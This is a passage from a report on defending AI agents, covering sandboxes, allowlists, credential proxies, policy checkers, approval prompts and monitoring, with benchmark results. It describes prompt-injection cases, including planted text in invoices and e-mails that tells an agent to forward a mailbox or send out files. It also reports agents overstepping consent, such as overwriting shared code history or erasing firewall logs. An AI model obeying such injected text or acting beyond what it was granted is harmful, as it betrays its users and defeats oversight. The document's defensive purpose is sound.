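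The harness designed on AgentDojo also worked on AgentDyn, the benchmark of more open-ended tasks, where it solved 75% of tasks and no attack succeeded. CaMeL, as Li and colleagues adapted it, solved none. This supports the earlier suspicion that committing to a program in advance hurts performance more when the work is open-ended, although a complete failure may partly reflect the adaptation. On another benchmark, an attacker who rewrote the planted text after each failure raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 17.9% over 16 attempts. EvoSafeHarness thus makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that the shop gets from its refund tool.

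### The Codex sandbox and its gaps

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in the user's own working environment and relies on the operating system to restrict them. According to OpenAI, the restrictions also apply to every process that a command starts. This closes the gap that NVIDIA found in harness checks. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the reasons for the defaults and describes their weaknesses.

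| Default | Reason | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the project folder, except to protected settings in `.git` and `.codex` | The agent can edit code without constant approvals | It can alter a package in the project that another program later runs outside the sandbox |
| Commands can read most files the user can | Compilers and build tools need files outside the project | Those files may include API keys |
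| Commands have no network access | They can't upload what they read | They can't download packages either |

Letting commands read almost everything by default is tolerable mainly because the network is also off by default, so they can't send what they read anywhere. If the payments key is in a settings file on the developer's laptop, a Codex command can read it but can't use it to issue a refund. Once the developer turns on the network, a command could issue the refund or send the key elsewhere.

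Developers can easily open the network further than they intend. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy that restricts commands to chosen destinations is a separate setting, off by default. A developer who turns on network access to download one package, but not the proxy, gives commands unrestricted outbound access. For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

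NVIDIA's security team requires network controls, a ban on writing outside the project, and protection for configuration files. Codex's defaults broadly cover all three. The team also recommends blocking reads outside the project, but OpenAI rejected that as a default because it would break too many ordinary tasks. A company whose developers keep valuable keys on their laptops could reasonably choose the stricter setting and list the extra folders its tools need.

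The cloud version of Codex splits each task into a setup phase and an agent phase. The setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts work. This suits projects with predictable dependencies, but an agent that discovers a missing package halfway through needs another way to get it.

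Users can also switch the sandbox off with a profile called `:danger-full-access`, which OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends only when they intend such broad access.

### File modes in Cowork

Cowork's virtual machine narrows access further by leaving out most of the user's files. For each folder it includes, Anthropic offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. With read-only access to the shop's accounts folder, an agent could summarise past refunds but couldn't alter the records. The no-delete mode guards against accidental deletion, which is common, but an agent that can write to a file may still be able to overwrite it with something useless.

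A folder boundary also depends on how the software handles symbolic links, which are file-system shortcuts. A link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so Anthropic warns developers to resolve the link before checking the path.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. The host enforces two of them from outside the virtual machine, so they would hold even if an attacker took full control of the guest operating system. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic keeps minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation.

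### An allowed address allows everything there

A network allowlist is a list of destinations that an agent may contact, and each entry permits everything the destination can do. To fix the Cowork upload leak described earlier, Anthropic added a proxy that examines requests to its own service and passes only those with the session token of the virtual machine the agent runs in. The proxy therefore blocks requests that use an attacker's key, even though they go to an allowed address. The usual advice is to keep checks away from the agent, but Anthropic put this one inside the virtual machine because the information needed to distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' was available only there, not on its servers.

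Approved package registries, code repositories and internal development services carry the same risk (InfoQ, 2026). Ordinary software could misuse them too, but an agent can work out new uses for a service while running.

Shared services are the hardest to restrict by address. GitLab, which runs coding agents on its own development platform, offers an optional list of well over 100 recommended domains. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that these domains could be used to steal data. The list includes GitHub and Amazon's S3 storage service, where a company and an attacker might both have accounts. A check on the domain alone would permit uploads to either account.

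If the shop puts the payment company on the allowlist, the agent can issue refunds of any size and do anything else its key permits there, perhaps make payouts or read customer records. The shop can avoid this by allowing only the address of its own gateway and giving the gateway one function, a refund that follows the rule.

### Strands Box adds memory to the rules

Strands Box, an open-source tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), combines an operating-system sandbox with rules based on what the agent has already done. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the tool has four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. The sandbox is meant to ensure that the agent can act on the outside world only through these checkpoints.

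Each checkpoint sends the proposed action to a policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits. All four checkpoints log to one history, so a rule can connect actions by different tools. For example, if an agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whether through a shell command or a Python program, a rule can block its later web requests. A check that considers each action alone would allow both the read and the request if each is acceptable on its own.

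AWS engineer Marc Brooker gives the example of a $100-a-day cap on a payments API. That is close to the shop's rule, but it would block honest $60 refunds to two different customers on the same day and allow a $90 refund on a stranger's order. To enforce the shop's actual rule, the policy would need the amount of each refund and a reliable record of who owns each order, but the history of the agent's actions doesn't supply that ownership record. The shop's gateway is still the better place to enforce the rule.

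Strands Box also has a gap that a developer could miss. If she grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces that grant, but the agent's reads and writes never reach the policy engine or its history. The rule about customer data therefore works only if the agent has to open the files containing that data through the checkpoints.

Brooker acknowledges that the design enlarges the trusted computing base. It must include complicated interpreters and software that intercepts network traffic, and a bug in any of these could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote that code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. Strands Box is a developer preview and has little record in use. It makes most sense for an agent that needs a shell and whose rules depend on earlier actions. An agent that only needs to stay out of a folder can use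 a plain sandbox, which requires trusting less code.

### A scale for enforcement strength

The agent sandbox taxonomy, an open project published in March 2026, grades limits from 0 to 4 by how hard they are to get around. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes the scale. The examples in the last column apply it to the agents discussed here.

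| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | A shell with unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The program has to cooperate | A setting that tells programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software enforces it; the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it | The refund check on the shop's server |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel enforces it and can't reverse it once applied | Codex's file limits on Linux |
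| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | A payments key that only the gateway holds |

An instruction in the model's context would score 1 at best. The refund check scores only 2, although it enforces the rule exactly, while a virtual machine can score 4 without limiting the size of a refund. A high score means that a limit is hard to bypass, and a developer still has to ask whether it is the right limit. The taxonomy partly allows for this by scoring seven areas separately, including files, network, credentials and actions, and by grading how finely each control can distinguish cases.

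The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for addressing threats. It counts data theft as addressed if the limits on files, network and credentials all score at least 2. For a combination of products, it takes the best score in each area. This can overstate the system's security, because an attacker will use the weakest route. For example, a proxy that protects one key at strength 4 doesn't protect a second key left in a settings file.

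Most of the project's scores for 26 products come from documentation, although the project supplies a program for testing a real sandbox. The Coder executive tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, but public accounts left out most of the information he needed. He scored the network boundary, which had failed, at 2. The scale gives buyers precise questions to ask vendors, but an untested score is only as reliable as the vendor's description.

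### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox can fail before the agent does anything, perhaps because somebody forgot to install it or the host denies it the privileges it needs. The system fails closed if it then stops, and fails open if it continues without protection.

GitLab's remote agents fail open by default. GitLab runs each agent job, which it calls a flow, inside a sandbox that Anthropic developed. If the sandbox is missing or can't start, the flow runs anyway and the job log shows a warning. The network rules also stop applying, so the flow can contact anything its host machine can, even if an administrator has written a strict allowlist.

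Since GitLab 19.6, administrators have been able to select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead of running unsandboxed. Individual projects can't override the setting. GitLab says that this still doesn't guarantee isolation for every project. It checks for a command named `srt`, and a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab recommends a firewall on the host machine, which doesn't depend on the command, to limit what unsandboxed jobs can reach.

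Failing open keeps work moving, which is a fair choice for a job with no secrets and nothing valuable within reach. It is a bad default for unattended agents, because nobody may read the logged warning before the job ends. Some of Codex's checks fail closed instead. Its network proxy blocks a destination if the address lookup fails, and an action that needs automatic review doesn't run if the reviewer fails or times out. For containers that don't support Codex's sandbox, OpenAI tells developers to set up isolation in the container and then turn the sandbox off explicitly, so they at least know which boundary is left.

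The refund tool needs the same decision. If the order database is down, the tool can't confirm who owns the order, so it should refuse the refund and pass the customer to a person.

### Do narrow shared agents need a sandbox?

Octopus Deploy, which sells software-deployment tools, argues that sandboxes matter mainly for local agents, the general assistants that people set up on their own machines with their own files and credentials. Companies build shared agents for specific tasks and run them as services. The tools that shared agents call are typically ordinary web services. Octopus concludes that companies can secure those tools with their existing practices and that "sandbox" has little meaning for them.

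This is mostly right for the shop's support bot, which can't run code the model wrote. Putting the refund function in a virtual machine might limit the damage from a bug in that function, but it wouldn't help enforce the $100 limit. The developer's time is better spent on the ownership check and on giving each function a narrow credential.

However, the argument depends on the agent being narrow, and a shared agent may not be. GitLab's flows run on shared infrastructure and can execute code. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* says that sandboxing, together with restrictions on scope and tools, breaks up the lethal trifecta in these flows, and that modes without strict tool restrictions rely mainly on human approval. Several of the examples Octopus cites also sandbox code execution. Whether an agent needs a sandbox is better judged by whether any of its tools runs code or commands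 supplied by the model than by who shares the agent.

A support bot often connects to the order service with a single account that can open every customer's orders. An ordinary authentication check on that account would therefore accept a request for another customer's order. The service has to check the customer's identity as well as the bot's, which is why `session.customer` matters in the refund code.

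Octopus sets aside the harm a model could do through its text alone, on the grounds that people don't usually read a shared agent's output, but customers read everything a support bot tells them. The bot could tell a customer that a $900 refund is on its way without calling the refund tool, and the tool's checks would then never apply. The shop could have the tool write every official confirmation, so that the amount always matches the payment, but the bot could still make a false promise elsewhere in the conversation.

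## How should an agent be given permissions and credentials?

The support bot reaches the order service through an account the shop set up for it. An agent that someone starts on their own computer usually has no account of its own and uses theirs. An operating system decides which files a program may open mainly by checking who started it, so it treats the agent as that person. Help Net Security's *Nono* points out that a coding agent may open a configuration file, find a working cloud key and use it, because the person who launched it could have done so.

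Letting an agent inherit its user's permissions takes no effort, but it nearly always gives the agent more access than the task requires. If a bookkeeper's account can open the payroll, the contracts and ten years of mail, so can an agent she asks to rename some files. Her employer accepts her broad access because it trusts her judgement and can hold her responsible, but neither reason applies to a program that a stranger can influence through a web page.

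### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a fault in a computer system that many customers shared. The system's compiler, which turned customers' source code into programs, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

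Every permission check worked as intended. But the compiler was acting for both the system's owner and the customer, and it couldn't specify whose permission it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer then has to pass the compiler a capability for a file she can write to, not just a file's name, and she can't pass on a permission she doesn't have.

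Agents fit Hardy's description even better than the compiler did. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, while an agent's model receives its instructions and third-party text in one stream. The agent acts with the same authority whichever it follows.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's normal work, so nobody notices for some time. In another scenario, a malicious employee outside the IT department asks an update agent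 to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its write access allows it to.

### Four ways to grant authority

| Grant | When someone decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed per agent | Once, at set-up | The support bot may read orders and refund up to $100 | Has to cover every task the agent will ever get |
| Per task | When the user makes a request | An agent may read one folder and write to one address until it has finished | Someone has to work out the grant from the request |
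| Per tool call | As each call runs | A tool gets one file and one service, and loses both when it returns | A series of permitted calls can still add up to harm |
| By human approval | When the agent asks | The user confirms a payment | People stop reading the requests |

A fixed grant suits the support bot because its tasks are all alike. The developer can compare its permissions with its jobs, and neither is likely to change much by next month. A general agent's fixed grant has to include everything any task might need, such as the payment card in the Lisbon example, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can use all of it.

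Fixed permissions also become outdated. The six agencies warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, because an attacker who gets in later can use permissions approved under different circumstances. They also give two examples of permissions that were too broad from the beginning: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox.

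The four kinds can be combined, with each longer-lived grant limiting the shorter-lived ones. A company might decide that its assistant may never touch payroll. Each request would then get a few of the permissions the company allows, and each call would get only the ones it needs from those. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends such narrow, short-lived access and adds that no model, harness or tool may grant itself authority. If an agent can edit its task grant, that grant works like a fixed one in practice.

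### One request as a policy

Suppose that in October the bookkeeper tells her assistant to "e-mail this month's invoices to accounting". A grant for that task might look like this:

```
may list and read   /invoices/2026-10/*.pdf
may send            one e-mail
    to              accounting@shop.example
    attachments     only files from /invoices/2026-10/
expires             once the e-mail has gone, or after 30 minutes
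everything else     refused
```

Nearly every line settles something the request left open. "This month's invoices" could mean those dated October or those that arrived in October. "Accounting" could be a colleague, a shared mailbox or an outside firm. The software should look up the address in the company's directory, because an address taken from a recent e-mail might belong to whoever sent it. The expiry keeps an instruction hidden in an invoice from taking effect during a later task that has more permissions.

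If one of the invoices contains an instruction to forward the bookkeeper's mailbox to a stranger, the assistant can't carry it out, because the grant covers neither the mailbox nor the stranger's address. Like a fixed plan, the grant would not stop a forged invoice, and it might not stop a misleading sentence in the e-mail.

It also matters when software writes the grant. *ToolFence* compiles its grants from the user's authenticated request and the developer's tool descriptions before the agent reads anything from outside, so an attacker's text can't influence the grants.

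### A placeholder in place of the key

The mail service will not accept the e-mail without a key. If the agent holds that key, it can bypass the policy, as with the shop's payments key. The key would also still work after the 30 minutes were up.

Credential substitution keeps the key away from the agent. Nono, the open-source sandbox that Help Net Security describes, gives each tool call a "phantom" credential, which stands in for the real one:

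```
the tool sends      mail request + placeholder
the proxy checks    is this service approved for this call?
the proxy sends     mail request + real key
```

The proxy runs outside the sandbox and fetches the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain or a password manager. It adds the key only to requests going to approved services, and the tool's authority ends when the call ends. The vault in Anthropic's Managed Agents works on the same principle.

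Keeping the raw key out of the agent's reach prevents theft. Someone who tricks the agent into revealing its credential gets a string that the mail service doesn't recognise, so they have nothing to sell or use later. NVIDIA considers this protection a stronger boundary than narrowing what the key can do.

As in the Git example, it doesn't prevent misuse of an approved call, such as sending the wrong file through the right mail service, so the key is still worth narrowing. A key that can send mail but not delete it limits what a hijacked agent can do during the call, but the system still needs to enforce a policy on recipients and attachments.

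### Policies that change during the task

Two of the October invoices are missing from the folder because the suppliers sent them by email, so the assistant needs to search the mailbox. The task fails if the assistant's permissions can't change, but if they expand whenever it finds a reason, an attacker can expand them by supplying one.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permissions narrow automatically but requires approval to widen them. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, as a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code refuses any call that no rule allows. After each tool result, the model may propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the update counts as widening.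 This has to include updates that drop one permission and add another, because otherwise an agent could gain any permission through a series of swaps.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed. The first policy allows only a search for that message. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack. Allowing these actions expands the policy, so someone has to approve the change. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to `alice`, which requires no approval. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model follows it and proposes adding `send_email`, the solver marks the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

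On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with an approver who accepts every expansion, to represent a careless user, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. The solver's check contributed little to the 1.0% result because its verdict had no effect in those runs. Most of the protection came from the policies, which were usually narrow enough to block the attacks.

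*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because malicious text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits, and because the guarantee is only as good as the policies, which people find hard to write correctly. Requiring approval to expand permissions addresses the first problem if the approver is paying attention, but it doesn't address the second.

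### Results on benchmarks

The systems below all check tool calls with ordinary code. AgentDojo and ASB test how well agents resist planted instructions. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, where the agent must follow the company's written policy while handling a simulated customer's requests.

| System and test | Attacks that succeed, or calls that break policy | Tasks completed without an attack |
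|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| Progent, AgentDojo banking, re-run by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | Same or better |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench retail | 30.8% → 6.9% | Same or better |
| LEANGUARD, τ²-bench | At least 33 forbidden calls → none | No significant change |

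*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a company's policy document into fixed rules once, before the agent starts work, whereas Progent writes new rules for each request. When Yu, Kim and Choi re-ran Progent on a smaller open model, 16 attacks got past it. Twelve of them exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which explains much of the difference between the two systems. Such a request doesn't name an account, so rules written from it can't specify the right one, and a payment to the attacker's account is allowed. NOMOS had a standing rule that money may go only to someone the user has named or has paid before.

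That rule also blocks legitimate actions. When the user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the correct account number appeared only in the file, so NOMOS refused the payment. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, repairing one rule that had never taken effect stopped the 15 of 105 attacks that had been getting through, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Much of what people do on Slack involves someone they have just read about, and the repaired rule stops the agent from writing to anyone the user hasn't named.

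Part of the improvement in the airline figure comes from the agent attempting less. Without NOMOS it made 353 calls that changed something, and with NOMOS it made 116. The starting rate also falls from 66.3% to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the airline's rule about customer confirmation. Yu and colleagues work for the company that built NOMOS, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests.

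In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When the policy forbids a call, the software can return the rule that the call broke, or search for a similar call that provably satisfies the policy. No forbidden call ran in tests with five open models, which follows from the design if the software works and every call goes through it. Agents made fewer repeated attempts when given the reason for a refusal than when given a bare refusal, and four of the five models completed more tasks.

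### Capabilities that a compiler can check

A rule about tool calls applies to one call at a time or to a history of calls. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to Hardy's remedy and uses the programming language to do the checking. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. A program can access a file or the network only through a capability, which is an ordinary value in the program that someone has given it. Each piece of code has a type, a label the compiler uses to identify what kind of thing it is, and here the type also records which capabilities the code can use. If the types don't fit, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

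Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can work on the contents only by handing the wrapper a function that holds no capabilities:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)      accepted
secret.map(text => file.write(text))      rejected: uses `file`
```

The function on the first line can transform the text but cannot send it anywhere, and its result stays in the wrapper. The second line tries to write the secret to a file, so its type includes `file` and the compiler rejects it. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents on her screen, while the agent's model receives only asterisks. To summarise a secret report, the agent passes it to a separate, trusted model whose answer comes back wrapped.

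A capability can also be granted for a single call and then expire. The agent asks for access to a folder for the length of one block of code, and before the program starts, the compiler rejects any code that would keep that access after the block ends.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models in a project folder containing secrets, with 131 trials for each model. The trials included planted instructions and users who asked for the secrets outright or posed as administrators. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The user was the attacker in 11 trials, and MiniMax leaked in 8 of those. When the researchers moved AgentDojo's standard tasks to the system, one injection succeeded.

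Writing typed programs had little effect on the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them correct mistakes. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with typed programs, compared with 43.3% without them.

The guarantee covers only the typed code. If the agent is allowed to start outside programs, the compiler can't check what they do, and the protection depends on the list of permitted commands. A general coding agent routinely starts outside programs, so it would still need a sandbox. Someone also has to put the right files in the wrapper and run a model trustworthy enough to read them. The Scala feature is experimental, though the reusable part of the system is only about 1,000 lines. The types control where secret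 data can go, but they don't check whether an action is wise, so a program that cancels the wrong reservation still compiles.

### Turning a sentence into a policy

All of these systems reliably enforce a policy once they have one, but none can show that the policy matches what the person meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that proving this would require showing that the person's instruction and the formal policy allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the system can reach. Software can't check this directly, because the instruction is ambiguous and any program's interpretation of it is a guess.

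The researchers divide the problem into three parts. The policy needs a fixed set of defined terms, such as a list of what counts as an invoice and who belongs to accounting. Requests may have to follow a restricted form so that a sentence can be reliably compared with its policy. Whatever translates the sentence should come with a limit on how far the resulting policy can stray from the sentence, but nobody has yet provided such a limit for everyday language.

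When a model extracted rules from τ²-bench's policy documents, Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. The sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could proceed. Simple checks against the list of tools caught this and similar faults without another model or a solver.

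Those checks can't catch a rule that runs correctly but misstates the policy. One phone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests made in successful runs. Replay requires a fixed policy and a stock of transcripts, which a general agent that gets a new request every few minutes doesn't have.

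Researchers therefore disagree about whether a model should write policies at all. Shi and colleagues think it has to, since no person will write rules for every request and asking about every action defeats the purpose of an agent. *ActGov* (2026) also has a model draft the policy, but compiles the draft into fixed checks and refines it on development tasks before use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that there is no specification to check a model-written policy against. An earlier system, *AgentSpec*, suggests how such policies typically fail. According to Yu and colleagues, the rules a model wrote for robots in that system were right about 96% of the time when they flagged something, but missed 29% of what they should have flagged.

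Letting a model judge each call as it happens is riskier than using a written policy because, as noted earlier, the model's answers can vary and an attacker's text can fool it. A written policy can be read, tested and replayed before anything depends on it, and it then gives the same answer every time. Yu and colleagues also found that one judging system, *PolicyGuard*, lengthened runs by 74% when they rebuilt it.

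But a judge can recognise harm that no rule anticipated, which is an advantage for a general agent. NVIDIA reasonably suggests that risk signals may reduce an agent's authority but never add to it. Under that rule, a judge can refuse calls that the policy allows but can't override its refusals. If the judge is wrong, the user either loses a task or is left with only the protection the policy already provided.

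### What happens when people approve each action

Human approval may help resolve this dispute, since the person who made the request knows what she meant, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention to approval prompts as they piled up. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, though that rate alone proves little because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

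A later experiment separates the two explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task in which one prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer at her own machine. Anthropic was also looking for evidence to support a product change. Even so, a check that misses most of the obvious cases is hard to rely on.

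Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which commands could write only inside the project and had no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, because most were unnecessary once the commands could no longer reach much that mattered.

The other change was auto mode, the automatic reviewer mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged.

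| | Harmless commands blocked | "Overeager" actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass makes the product pleasant to use but also lets more actions through. The 0.4% figure is fairly reliable because it comes from 10,000 real commands by Anthropic's staff. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

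In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. This is another case of the translation problem, in which a model has to decide how much an instruction permits. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an outside stress test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions on tasks designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Such cases are rarer in ordinary work, but they are where a user most needs a check.

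Auto mode blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands from the tester study. It is clearly better than a tired user at catching obvious dangers, and Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. But Anthropic says it doesn't replace careful review of important infrastructure and should run inside a sandbox.

People review an agent's requests better when the requests are broader and less frequent. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. This is a reason to ask the bookkeeper once about the invoice policy, and again if the assistant wants to search her mailbox, rather than about each file.

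### Whose account should the agent use?

Companies haven't settled whether an agent should have its own account or act through its user's account. Anthropic suspects that the solution will combine the two. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in her computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a one-session token that can be cancelled without locking her out.

If the agent uses the bookkeeper's account, it can't do anything she couldn't, which rules out the firewall-log scenario, where an employee uses a more powerful agent's authority. But it can do everything she can, and the logs record its actions under her name, including some she may never have seen. If the agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer permissions than she has, revoke its access separately and tell their actions apart. But the agent is then a deputy with its own permissions, and anyone who can talk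 to it may be able to use them.

One way to combine the two approaches is to record both the agent's and the user's identities on every request and allow only what both may do. The assistant could then send invoices for the bookkeeper but not for a colleague who has no access to them. This rule doesn't fit every agent. Customers of the shop can't issue refunds, so a support bot limited to their permissions couldn't issue any either. The bot has to be a deputy that acts on its own authority, and the safeguard is the ownership check in its refund tool, which uses the customer's identity to decide how the bot may use that authority. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule may have no user present, in which case it needs an account with fixed permissions and a person who is responsible for it.

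The six agencies consider identity as important as privilege. They warn against long-lived keys and against sharing one key among several agents, since a stolen key lets an attacker act as any agent that uses it, and monitoring software tuned to normal behaviour may not flag the misuse. Their overall advice is more cautious than current practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude many of the coding agents that companies already run.

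NIST is at an earlier stage and has no finished standard for a company that has to choose an account for its agent today. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to adapt existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked companies and public bodies how they identify agents, authenticate them and control what they do, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a later post based on those comments, NIST says that many of the unsafe practices people described have troubled identity management for decades. It has released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback as it publishes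 material.

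## Where should monitoring sit, and what can it see?

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant sends an invoice to the wrong address. A record of the e-mail lets her employer find out what happened, while a check at the mail gateway could have blocked it. One component can both keep records and run checks, but a check must be completed within moments, using only the information available then. People can study a record for weeks with hindsight, but by then the e-mail has already been sent. An alert prevents harm only if someone responds before the action is complete.

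*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. It advises companies that deploy agents to protect those logs and set alerts on them. A developer could collect most of this in the harness, but that log would still omit much of what a general agent does.

### One test run, four records

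Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests, and the test program opens a settings file and contacts an outside address. The harness's log shows the user's request, the command and the text it returned. A gateway between the harness and the tools records the same command and result, but may not record the user's request. The operating system can record the program starting, the file it opened and the connection it made. A network proxy can log the destination, the time and the amount of data.

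| Observation point | What it can record | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Requests, context, model replies, tool calls | What a program does once it is running | Yes, if the model's code shares the harness's environment |
| Tool gateway | Arguments and results of each call | Actions that don't pass through it; often the user's request | Not if the gateway runs outside the sandbox |
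| Operating system | Files, processes, connections | The purpose of an action; its effects inside remote services | Not without administrator rights or a flaw in the system |
| Network | Destinations; contents too, if a proxy decrypts them | Local changes; the purpose of the traffic | Not if the proxy is outside the sandbox and is the only way out |

For the support bot, the gateway is probably the best single place to monitor, because every action passes through it with its order number and amount. An agent with a shell needs at least two observation points, because the harness can't track what a command does once it is running. Operating-system monitoring can track that, but it doesn't show the command's purpose, so writing a data-analysis script looks the same as writing a malicious one.

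*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two views from outside the agent. The paper's tool, also called AgentSight, uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to capture both the agent's exchanges with its model and the system events that follow. It links them by checking which process started which, whether an event came within a fraction of a second of a model reply, and whether the same file names or addresses appear in both. In one test, hidden text led an agent to send out a system file while building a project. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model used these to flag the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%, but the evidence for detection comes from case studies, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

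Links based on time and process ancestry break if an agent schedules a job and then exits. When the job runs an hour later, the system's scheduler starts it, so it is not a descendant of the agent's process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to every file the agent writes, and any process that later opens the file inherits the label. In their test, an investigator could trace the scheduled job back to the model exchange that created it. The tool slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or miss a real connection, and either error could mislead an investigator.

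### Who can change the log

A log stored in the sandbox is lost if the sandbox is destroyed, and one held only in the harness's memory is lost if the harness crashes. Anthropic's Managed Agents avoids both problems by storing the session log separately.

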